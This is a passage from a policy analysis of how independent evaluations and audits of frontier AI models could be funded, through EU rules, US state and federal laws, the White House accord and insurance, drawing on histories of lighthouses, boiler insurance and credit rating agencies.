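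The second exception could remove much of the rule's effect. A developer that offers a low fee, little time and strict secrecy may well find that no good evaluator applies. But without the exception, while evaluators are scarce, an organisation that was the only one able to do a required test could charge almost as much as the developer would lose by staying out of Europe. The Crown limited this kind of power by fixing lighthouse tolls. The Code does not fix fees, so the exception gives developers some protection against overcharging, but it also lets some models go untested. A better rule might require the developer to offer reasonable terms before claiming that nobody was available.

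The Act lets the Commission fine these companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement is due to begin in August 2026. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, so the tie could support expensive tests. A developer could avoid the Act by keeping a model off the European market. Releasing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would not be enough, because the Act's exemptions for open models do not cover those with systemic risk.

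### American state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The law does not require them to hire any, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so. Disclosure makes a missing evaluation harder to hide, but it pressures the developer only if customers or investors care.

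New York's RAISE Act is similar. Legislators originally included a compulsory audit, but according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the requirement disappeared during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence.

In July 2026 Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the first American law to make frontier developers hire outside auditors. It covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that each will need an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must have expertise in frontier AI safety and must check both the company's compliance with the law and the internal controls that support it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*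 (2026) describes this as a move from self-reporting to verification and compares it to the audits of large online platforms required by the European Union's Digital Services Act.

The audit tests a company largely against its own published promises. If a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for help with biological weapons, the auditor can check whether it did, but there may be no promise to check about water plants if the framework doesn't mention them. A developer can therefore make the audit easier by promising less, and the law will fund more checking of records and procedures than new research into what models can do.

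Outsiders may also learn little from an audit. No state agency has an explicit right to see an unredacted audit report, according to DLA Piper (2026), although the developer must keep a copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. This makes it harder for the state to tell a thorough audit from a lenient one.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If an audit costs $5 million, a developer that expects a single fine would save money by refusing the audit. The attorney general might find several violations, and a company that openly broke a safety law would lose more than the fine. Still, the penalty alone gives a developer little reason to buy an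 expensive audit.

A company that wanted to escape the Illinois audit would have to give up only that state, which has less than 4 per cent of the country's people, though leaving would not be easy for a company that sells over the internet. Illinois legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reports. That combined share would matter if the other two states added an audit as well. California is considering compulsory audits, though its lawmakers are "still learning about the pitfalls", according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

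New York City's law on hiring software shows how much depends on the definition of who must pay. The 2021 law requires employers to get an outside bias audit of automated hiring tools. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted audit reports. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, so an employer can decide that its tool doesn't count, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is right. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites this law as an example of a scope too narrow to change employers' behaviour. Illinois avoids part of the problem by using a company's revenue to decide who is covered, which is harder to dispute.

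### Protection from lawsuits

Governments can also reward developers for having their models evaluated instead of punishing them for not doing so. California's SB 813, introduced by State Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, proposed to let state-approved private bodies certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but an early version of the bill would have given developers a defence against lawsuits for injuries or property damage caused by a certified model.

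The value of such a certificate depends on how much the developer expects to lose in court. If a developer faces a 1 per cent chance each year of having to pay $4 billion, its expected loss is $40 million a year. A certificate that halved its chance of losing the case would be worth $20 million a year. That could pay for serious testing, including tests for dangers to people who aren't customers, because they can sue too.

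But a worthless certificate would save the developer the same $20 million, and the money would come from injured people who could no longer collect damages. The developer would also have less reason to take precautions that the certifier did not ask for. The bargain makes the public safer only if the required evaluation prevents more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have. A weaker protection might let the court assume that a certified developer had been careful but allow the victim to prove otherwise.

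The protection is also worth little if lawsuits are unlikely to succeed anyway. American law on harm caused by AI agents is unsettled. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes a warning of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in Anthropic's share prospectus, and OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. Clearer liability would make the certificate more valuable. The size of a possible disaster matters less than it might seem, because a company cannot lose more than it owns.

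Brundage and colleagues recommend a different kind of legal protection, for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow good practice. This would make evaluations cheaper and less risky to carry out, but it would not give developers a reason to pay for them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed a two-page accord on frontier AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: safeguards during training and deployment, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest.

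The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding". He told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). In early December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January to review compliance. But there is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

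Sir John Clayton also had promises, from 500 shipowners, but most of his lighthouses stayed dark. The accord has one advantage, because six companies can watch one another much more easily than 500 shipowners could. Everyone will notice if one of them has no auditor in January. It will be harder to notice if an auditor has too little time or access, so a company could keep its promise with the equivalent of the $100,000 check.

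The companies may also be paying for a chance to avoid stricter rules. If they expect that a scandal would lead Congress to regulate them, an audit is worth buying up to the cost of the regulation it might prevent. This loosely ties evaluation to the threat of regulation, but the tie weakens whenever legislation looks unlikely. Trump opposes new federal legislation, although the accord states that turning the commitments into law may eventually make sense.

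### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI before it, none of which had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations, but would not set binding federal safety standards.
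- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also rely on these organisations, and developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before either internal use or release.

An earlier version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from July, shows how private evaluators could get paid. A large developer would hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The developer could pay the auditor but could not make the payment depend on the findings, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. A very large developer would also have to retain a government-licensed verifier. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the verifier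 would judge whether the company was reducing catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, and would have to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The verifier's job is much broader than the annual audit. An auditor could approve a company that had kept a weak promise, but the verifier would judge whether the promise was good enough. That judgment could require the dangerous-capability tests that the Illinois law leaves out. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the July bill as the basis for a competitive market in verifiers. Competition might keep fees down, but the licence matters because competition could also let developers choose the most lenient verifier.

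The July bill would also have set a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and counted each day as a new violation, so a developer that went without an auditor for a year could have owed $365 million. In Illinois, the penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million. Both measures would require a fairly similar annual audit, but the larger federal fine could give developers reason to pay far more for one.

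One clause in the July text comes even closer to the old light dues. A large developer would have to register and pay a fee to develop or operate a frontier model. But the fee would cover only the cost of running the register, so evaluators would still depend on contracts with the companies they evaluate.

SAFE would move testing to government employees. It could fund tests with no commercial value, and developers could not choose a more lenient evaluator. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, which could create demand for private evaluation. But most of its measures would begin only 18 months after it passed, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

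Congress may pass none of these bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 AI bills House committees approved in the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. An evaluator deciding how many people to hire in 2027 can count on the Illinois law more than on any federal bill, but Illinois will not require an audit until 2028.

### Ways to avoid paying

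The ties differ in how much they involve the state. Van Zandt's scale runs from step 1, where the state does not enforce contracts, to step 5, where it provides the service and pays for it with taxes.

| Tie | Who can enforce it | Easiest way to avoid it | What it would mainly fund | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' demands | The customer | Sell to someone less demanding | Data security and reliability checks | 2 |
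| Cloud or app-store rules | The platform | Use another platform | Checks that protect the platform | 2 |
| Government purchasing | The purchasing agency | Sell only to private customers | Tests for dangers the government cares about | 2 |
| White House accord | Nobody | Buy a shallow audit | Checks of internal controls | 2 |
| Lawsuit protection | The courts | Go without a certificate | Whatever the certificate requires | Between 2 and 3 |
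| EU Code of Practice | The European Commission | Stay out of Europe, or find no evaluator | Dangerous-capability tests | Between 2 and 3 |
| Illinois law | The state attorney general | Promise less | Compliance audits | Between 2 and 3 |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR | The Commerce Department | Depends on the final thresholds | Independent verification | Close to 3 |
| SAFE | The Commerce Department | Delay until the rules begin | Government tests | 4 or 5 |

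The accord belongs at step 2 because the state enforces only the contracts that companies later sign with their auditors, as it would for any other business. The European and Illinois rules create compulsory demand, but unlike a lighthouse patent, they don't fix the price or give one evaluator a monopoly. FRONTIER and MONITOR come closer to step 3 by limiting the work to approved verifiers. SAFE would be at step 4 if developers paid for the government's tests and at step 5 if taxpayers did.

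Releasing a model's weights weakens private ties more than legal ones. Once anyone can download a model, its developer may have no sale to lose, and a cloud company cannot easily stop people from running the model elsewhere. A hospital can still refuse to use the model, but that puts little pressure on a developer who gives it away. Laws that apply to a developer because of its size or the computing power it used can still be enforced, provided the developer has business or property where a court can enforce a fine.

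Customers, app stores and most purchasing rules cannot force a company to have a model evaluated if it uses the model only internally. Such a model can still do harm, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The July version of FRONTIER covered internal use, and SAFE would require tests before internal use begins. But size thresholds can exempt some developers from audits. Illinois requires an audit only above $500 million in revenue, while the July bill required one only above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development. A laboratory that spent $5 billion training a model and sold almost nothing would not have to hire an auditor under either.

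## Would insurers pay for AI evaluation?

A developer that no law requires to hire an auditor may still want insurance, and an insurer can refuse to sell it without an inspection. Evaluation could therefore also be tied to insurance, with the advantage that the insurer wants an accurate verdict. An evaluator hired by the developer usually gets the same fee whether or not its report is right, whereas an insurer covering claims of up to $50 million can lose that much by trusting a wrong report.

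An insurer's spending on testing would depend on how much testing reduces claims. Suppose it covers a bank's AI agent for $50 million and estimates a 2 per cent chance each year of paying the full amount, an average cost of $1 million a year. If an evaluation led to repairs that halved the chance, the insurer would save an average of $500,000 a year and could profitably pay anything less than that for the evaluation. It could hire the evaluator itself, or require the bank to hire one and lower the premium in return.

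### Boilers and electrical goods

In the 1850s a steam boiler exploded almost every four days in the United States, according to Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*. Factory owners generally expected to lose a boiler and a worker or two. In Manchester, an association of steam users inspected boilers but did not pay for the damage if one exploded. *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper from an American actuarial society, suggests that this lack of coverage may have prompted the founding in 1859 of the Vulcan company, the first to add insurance to inspection.

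The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company followed in 1866. According to Munich Re, its founders thought that insurance would give factory owners a reason to have their boilers inspected and would guarantee a good inspection. According to a report reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023), the company's inspectors examined 1,030 boilers in January 1871, 363 of them from the inside, and tested 106 under hydraulic pressure. They found 431 defects and considered 163 dangerous, about one dangerous defect for every six boilers.

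In 1865, a boiler explosion at a German brewery killed one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first TÜV (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). The TÜV organisations now also inspect cars and medical devices.

Inspectors clearly found dangerous boilers, but it is harder to say how many explosions they prevented. In April 1869, Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* carried a report that one of the 2,500 boilers in Hartford's care had been slightly damaged that month. But explosions were rare for any one boiler. If the country had 50,000 boilers and one exploded every four days, 2,500 typical boilers would have had four or five explosions a year, and none in most months. Careful owners may also have been more likely to buy the insurance.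 Boilers eventually became much safer, but manufacturers also switched from iron to steel, Massachusetts introduced compulsory boiler rules in 1907, and engineers published a national code a few years later.

A badly made type of electric lamp could start fires in thousands of buildings, so testing it would help every fire insurer, and each had reason to let the others pay. In 1894 they jointly founded what became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) traces how shops and wholesale buyers came to expect the UL mark and how electrical codes came to require certified products. Manufacturers then had reason to pay for the tests themselves, and they now fund the laboratory instead of the insurers.

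Trout and colleagues credit UL's standards with saving lives. One of their examples is a circuit breaker that cuts the power when it detects sparking in a wire. UL published a standard for the breaker in 1996, and the American electrical code required the device from 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, a drop of 27 per cent. But the code applies mainly to new wiring, and over those 23 years many old houses got new wiring anyway. The example is also better evidence for standards than for insurance, because UL no longer depended on insurers' money.

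Anaesthesia provides better evidence that insurers themselves can improve safety. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers let anaesthetists study confidential claims to work out what had gone wrong. Insurers then cut premiums by 15 to 25 per cent for doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better monitoring equipment also arrived in those years, though the claims helped show doctors why they needed it. The insurers had the great advantage of a large collection of similar accidents to learn from.

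### What insurers cover now

Many companies have had some AI cover without asking for it, because their ordinary policies did not mention AI. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent" in this way. An insurer that doesn't realise it is covering an AI agent will not pay to have the agent tested.

American insurers have begun to remove this cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard wording for most American general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons 2026), excludes injury and damage "arising out of" any trained model that can create content such as text, images or code. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a broader exclusion that also applies to professional liability and to claims against company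 directors. State regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of such exclusion forms.

Insurers have not settled on how to treat AI. In September most insurers' policies still did not mention it, according to *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026). In November *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reported Erin Kenneally's view that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding coverage for it. Her company hopes to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI risks, so she has a reason to stress the gap in coverage. Meanwhile, some British insurers have started to cover AI explicitly in their main commercial policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

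An exclusion takes away the insurer's reason to care whether an AI system is safe. But it may lead customers to seek separate AI cover, and an insurer that sells such cover has to ask what it is insuring. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 26 insurance products, types of policy and exclusions. The largest limit it lists for a specialist AI liability policy is $50 million, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Armilla, another specialist, raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured promises about how well AI models will perform, and its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler began selling AI liability cover to small businesses in March 2026. Leung and colleagues worked from insurers' public descriptions, so the contracts may cover less. Trout and colleagues add that the new policies are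 expensive and often narrow.

### An insurer with its own standard

AIUC comes closest to copying the boiler companies. According to Fortune (2025), it launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including a co-founder of Anthropic. It maintains a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, tests agents against it, and offers insurance priced on the results.

The standard covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. To deal with made-up answers, for example, it requires citations that users can follow, filters that check each answer against its sources, and a test that the agent must pass. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman, an auditing firm, collects the evidence for the audit. The company selling the agent renews its certificate every year and has the agent retested at least quarterly, according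 to the newsletter Why You Should Join. AIUC also revises the standard quarterly, while some rival standards go years between revisions.

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to get an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1 certification, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. It got the policy after more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other tests. The insurance covers the seller and its customers if the agent fails, and Reinsurance News reports that safer agents get better terms.

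The agent's seller pays AIUC, so AIUC has some of the usual reasons to be lenient. Critics also object that the same company writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. AIUC's founders reply that if they certify a bad agent, the claims will cost them money. The strength of this reply depends on who pays the claims. Leung and colleagues list AIUC among the intermediaries that sell policies on behalf of larger insurers. If those insurers bear most of the losses, they have more reason than AIUC to make sure its tests are strict, and they can stop backing it if claims are too high.

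AIUC-1 also tests only the finished agent, not the frontier model it runs on, and has no requirements for the company that supplies that model. It could fund tests of whether an airline's booking agent invents refunds, but not a study of whether a new model helps beginners make a biological weapon.

### One fault, many claims

Insurers have a good reason to avoid covering faults in the underlying model. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies with limits of $10 million each, and each customer has a 1 per cent chance a year of a full claim. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays about ten claims a year, or $100 million, and hardly ever more than twenty. If all the customers use the same model and only a fault in that model can cause a claim, the insurer still pays an average of $100 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It would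 need about fifty times as much money in reserve as it would for independent failures, and would have to charge customers for holding it.

Real AI deployments are somewhere in between, but three developers supply more than 80 per cent of them. Leung and colleagues found no publicly available product that covers the combined losses of many insurers from one model's failure. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of the underlying model for now. This protects insurers but leaves them with no financial stake in whether the model is safe. The exclusion may also be hard to enforce, since without detailed logs an insurer often cannot tell whether the model or the customer's own software caused a loss.

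Insurers also have few past claims to help them price rare disasters. This could make evaluations more valuable to them, because a test can provide evidence before anything goes wrong. Insurers have priced rare disasters before. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious accident would occur about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report estimated once in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers were roughly right. But reactors changed slowly, while the length of task AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, according to an estimate cited by Trout and colleagues. An insurer's judgement of this year's model may therefore be little help in judging next year's.

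### What a developer can afford to lose

Suppose a developer with assets of $2 billion has a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, for which it would be fully liable. The harm averages $100 million a year. But the developer cannot lose more than its $2 billion, so its average loss is only $2 million a year. It has no financial reason to pay for insurance above $2 billion, because that would protect only its victims.

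An evaluation costing $5 million a year would lead to repairs that halve the risk. It would prevent an average of $50 million of harm a year, ten times its cost. An insurer covering the developer for $2 billion would save only $1 million in claims, so it would not pay for the evaluation. A larger policy would change its mind:

| Cover | Average claims a year | Saving from halving the risk | Would the insurer pay $5 million for the evaluation? |
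|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion, bought voluntarily | $2 million | $1 million | No |
| $20 billion, required by law | $20 million | $10 million | Yes |
| $100 billion, required by law | $100 million | $50 million | Yes |

The uninsured developer would also have saved only $1 million from the evaluation. Voluntary insurance therefore does not make the evaluation worth more to the people paying for it. It moves the reason to pay from the developer to the insurer, who may be more expert and less tempted to ignore bad news. It also gives the developer less reason to be careful (moral hazard). Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts more than make up for this.

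The largest developers are worth far more than $2 billion, so only a larger disaster would exceed what they can pay. But much of their value depends on investors' expectations of future profits, which a disaster caused by one of their models could destroy just as victims filed their claims.

### Harm outside the policy

A liability insurer pays only for harm its customer is legally liable for. The owners of the water plants in the earlier example had no claim against the developer, so its insurer would have no more reason than the developer to buy the water-plant test. The same goes for harm that people cannot trace to a particular model, or that is spread so thinly that nobody sues. Clearer liability would give insurers reason to pay for more testing, which is why Koivula and Tlaie think discounts for evaluated developers would work only alongside strong liability laws. Insurance also does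 not normally cover harm the customer causes on purpose.

Competition can weaken testing even where the law is clear. An insurer that demands a three-month evaluation may lose customers to one that sends a questionnaire, which looks like the better deal until claims arrive. Trout and colleagues think this happened in insurance against hacking. Insurers could have insisted earlier on simple protections such as a second login step, but intense competition for business left them little power to do so. A surge of ransomware attacks then drove premiums up sharply in 2020 and 2021.

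An insurer may also keep what it learns to itself. If its tests show which agents are likely to fail, it can price policies better than its rivals, an advantage it would lose by publishing the results. Major cyber insurers did not form a company to share their data until 2021. After an accident, the insurer and its customer may both want to hide a report showing what went wrong, because victims could use it in court. The public could still benefit from any fixes, but outsiders would have no more reason to trust the developer.

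*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, argues that these problems should be smaller for catastrophes. No insurer could cover a catastrophe alone, so insurers would have to pool their money, and members of a pool have little reason to hide safety research from one another. Pooling would help insurers learn, but it would not give them a reason to share the research with the public.

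### Compulsory cover and government backing

The usual answer to limited assets is to make developers buy more insurance than they would choose. Trout favours a narrow rule that would make a few leading developers insure against catastrophes and leave everyday losses to the market. He would prefer a single specialist insurer, ideally a customer-owned mutual. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owns, because it would then be inspecting itself. He cites a study of oil and gas drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can reduce harm. Trout works for AIUC, which could gain from more demand for AI insurance, although he says the company did not fund the research.

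If there were only one insurer, developers could not shop around for easier tests. That insurer could overcharge, as some lighthouse owners did, but if it were a mutual, its customers would own it and would be overcharging themselves. They would also have a reason to inspect one another, because each would help pay for the others' disasters. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer gave discounts for good performance. Serious accidents became rarer, though government regulators also became stricter.

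Mutual insurance may be harder for AI developers than it was for nuclear operators. Power companies mostly served separate areas, so they could show their plants to one another without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. A disaster involving one member's model could also reduce the value of all the member companies, weakening the mutual when it was needed most.

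Finding enough money is also a problem. The $20 billion of compulsory cover in the example is 400 times the limit of the largest specialist policy now on sale. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for AI disasters costing more than $50 billion, and look to government for the rest. They base this on the American system for nuclear accidents, in which private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government stands behind losses above that.

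Government backing can bring in private insurers who would otherwise stay away, but it may also reduce what they spend on testing. Suppose the government in the example covers all losses above $20 billion for free. The evaluation would still save the insurer $10 million a year, so the insurer would buy it. A second evaluation that cost $12 million and halved the remaining risk would save the government $20 million but the insurer only another $5 million, so the insurer would not buy it.

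The government could correct this by charging the developer for its share of the risk and lowering the charge when an evaluation leads to repairs. The two evaluations together would then cut the fair charge from $80 million a year to $20 million, giving the developer reason to pay for both. The government has taken in slightly more money from the nuclear scheme than it has spent on it. By contrast, the American backstop for terrorism insurance, created after the September 2001 attacks, is a plain subsidy, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness.

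Governments could also create demand without insuring anything themselves. Brundage and colleagues recommend that regulators quickly decide insurers' pending requests to exclude AI from their policies, and that governments buy frontier AI only from companies with explicit cover for its risks. A developer would then know whether it was insured. But unless the government also set a high minimum for that cover, a developer could satisfy the purchasing rule with a $50 million policy, and an insurer with only $50 million at stake would have little reason to pay for a study of a $100 billion disaster.

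## What happened when credit rating agencies began charging the companies they rate?

The big American credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, first sold their ratings to investors and then, in the early 1970s, began charging the companies they rated. Because the same firms sold the same product both ways, they are the closest historical test of what happens when AI developers pay for their own evaluations. An insurer that underestimates a customer's risk pays for the mistake when the claims arrive, but a rating agency usually pays nothing when a borrower it rated highly goes bankrupt, so it mainly stands to lose its reputation.

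### From manuals to fees

John Moody published the first ratings in 1909, in a book that graded railway bonds (loans that investors can buy and sell) by letter. No law gave anyone a reason to buy the book, but Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) found in *The Value of Ratings* that its grades changed bond yields, the returns that investors demand for lending. Three competitors began publishing ratings over the next fifteen years, and two of them later merged to form Standard & Poor's (S&P). This subscriber-pays business, in which the users of an assessment pay for it, lasted about sixty years.

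Moody's started charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Did Asset Complexity Trigger Ratings Bias?* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) repeats the usual explanation, that photocopiers made ratings easy to share with people who hadn't paid. One subscriber could copy the manual for a dozen others, and a rating is only a few letters long, so it is about as hard to keep from non-payers as any information could be.

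Nobody has settled whether the photocopier caused the change. The Penn Central railway's bankruptcy in 1970 frightened lenders, which gave sound companies a reason to pay Moody's for a good rating. But it should also have made lenders more willing to pay for ratings themselves. Regulation is a third possible explanation. In 1936 American bank regulators had barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative, so a company without a good rating could not sell bonds to banks. The agencies may have been slow to notice that they could charge companies for that access.

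In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, strengthened this tie by using ratings to decide how much capital brokers had to hold against their bonds. It counted only ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies, at first Moody's, S&P and Fitch, and other regulators adopted the same list. The rule came too late to explain the switch to charging issuers, but it made the new arrangement secure. Over the next 25 years the SEC admitted only four more agencies, without publishing its criteria, and mergers had brought the number back to three by the end of 2000.

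Once a rule requires a rating, people need the rating whether or not they trust it. Some regulated investors may even prefer a generous rating, because a risky bond with a high rating pays more interest than a safe bond with the same rating. A fund manager can then take extra risk and still appear to follow the rules.

### The years when only one agency charged

For about four years, Moody's charged issuers and S&P did not, although both rated many of the same bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this difference to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. If S&P's ratings rose after 1974 because companies had become safer, Moody's ratings of the same bonds should have risen too. A rise only at S&P would suggest that something had changed at S&P.

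While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. According to Jiang and colleagues, the average increase was about 20 per cent of a rating category, as if S&P had moved one bond in five from A to AA. The higher ratings lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving it an average of $51,000 a year. The increase appeared only where expected fees were higher, which gave S&P more to gain, or where credit quality was lower, which gave the issuer more need of a favour.

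The comparison is good, but it covers only one agency's switch. Anything else that changed S&P's methods in mid-1974 would look like an effect of the fee. The sample also begins after Moody's had started charging, so it cannot show whether Moody's ratings rose in 1970.

Higher ratings are not necessarily worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) looks at the same period and finds that the more optimistic ratings from agencies that charged issuers predicted higher profits later. After the switch, these agencies also became better and quicker at predicting defaults, compared with agencies that still charged investors. The suggested reason is that companies share more private information with a rater they have a contract with.

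Better information should lower some ratings and raise others. It could still raise the average if S&P had previously given companies lower ratings because it lacked information about them. But it doesn't obviously explain why ratings rose only for the bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest. The agencies probably learned more from their new clients and also became slightly more lenient with them. In AI the two effects can be separated, because METR has seen confidential material at Anthropic without taking the company's money.

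### When does an agency shade its verdict?

An agency has a financial reason to give a better verdict than it believes when

*F* > *p* × *L*,

where *F* is the profit it would lose by being honest, *p* is the chance that investors find out it shaded the verdict, and *L* is the profit it would lose if they did.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an agency would lose $500 million if investors stopped trusting it, and that an inflated rating has a 1 per cent chance of being exposed. The expected loss from inflating the rating is $5 million. That is far more than the $100,000 an ordinary company's rating brings in, but less than the $30 million of business an investment bank might bring. With the bank as a client, the chance of exposure would have to exceed 6 per cent before the agency did better financially by rating honestly. *F* therefore includes all the business the client might take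 elsewhere, not just the fee for the rating in question.

The other two terms, *p* and *L*, also vary. In a boom, few borrowers default, so an inflated rating is less likely to be exposed and *p* falls. *L* falls if the law requires investors to use ratings, because they must keep using them even after a scandal. *L* may also be lower for a new kind of product, because the agency has not yet earned a reputation for judging it.

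Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, found that reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. That share was shrinking in the years before 2008.

### Mortgage securities before 2008

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of loans or bonds divided into slices. The owners of the top slice are paid first and lose nothing until the lower slices have lost everything. The bank that assembled the pool earned more if a rating agency rated a larger part of it AAA, the highest grade.

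Thousands of companies and public bodies issued ordinary bonds, but only a few investment banks put together most mortgage-backed securities, and rating agencies earned larger profit margins on these. A bank that disliked one rating could threaten to move all of its business to another agency. The threat was realistic, as Moody's lost market share in 2007 after it tightened its standards for securities backed by commercial mortgages.

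Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, used one leading agency's data on 916 CDOs to compare the AAA slice supported by the agency's own computer model with the slice it approved. According to an earlier draft of the paper, 84 per cent of the agency's adjustments enlarged the AAA slice, and on average it added 12.1 per cent of the deal. It added most to the deals with the smallest modelled AAA slices. In the lowest fifth, the modelled slice was 42.6 per cent of the deal and the agency approved 69.4 per cent. In the fifth with the largest modelled slices, it added almost nothing.

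Deals with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. Until April 2007, 91.2 per cent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA, one grade lower. With the adjustments and the looser default standard combined, the slices sold as AAA had on average the protection appropriate to BBB, the lowest investment grade. By mid-2009, 90 per cent of the CDO slices issued between 2005 and 2007 with an AAA rating from S&P had lost it, and 80 per cent had fallen below BBB.

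The agencies said that almost nobody had foreseen such a fall in house prices, which is partly right. The products were new and had little history, and even an honest analyst will get ratings wrong with a model that underestimates how many mortgages will fail together. But this explains only errors in the model, and Griffin and Tang found that the agency's model had been more accurate than its final ratings. The legitimate reasons they tested for overriding the model, such as an experienced manager or insurance on the deal, did not account for the adjustments. They could not observe motives, however, and they acknowledge that when the SEC searched more than two million of the agencies' emails, the evidence of mishandling was mainly a few embarrassing messages.

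The pattern across products also fits the inequality. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* reports that structured securities, which include CDOs, were Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008 and defaulted unusually often at every grade. Bonds issued by public bodies brought in the least revenue and defaulted much less often. A summary in the Review of Finance also links the errors to revenue. But structured securities were also the hardest to judge, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of fees from that of difficulty.

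### Shopping for the best verdict

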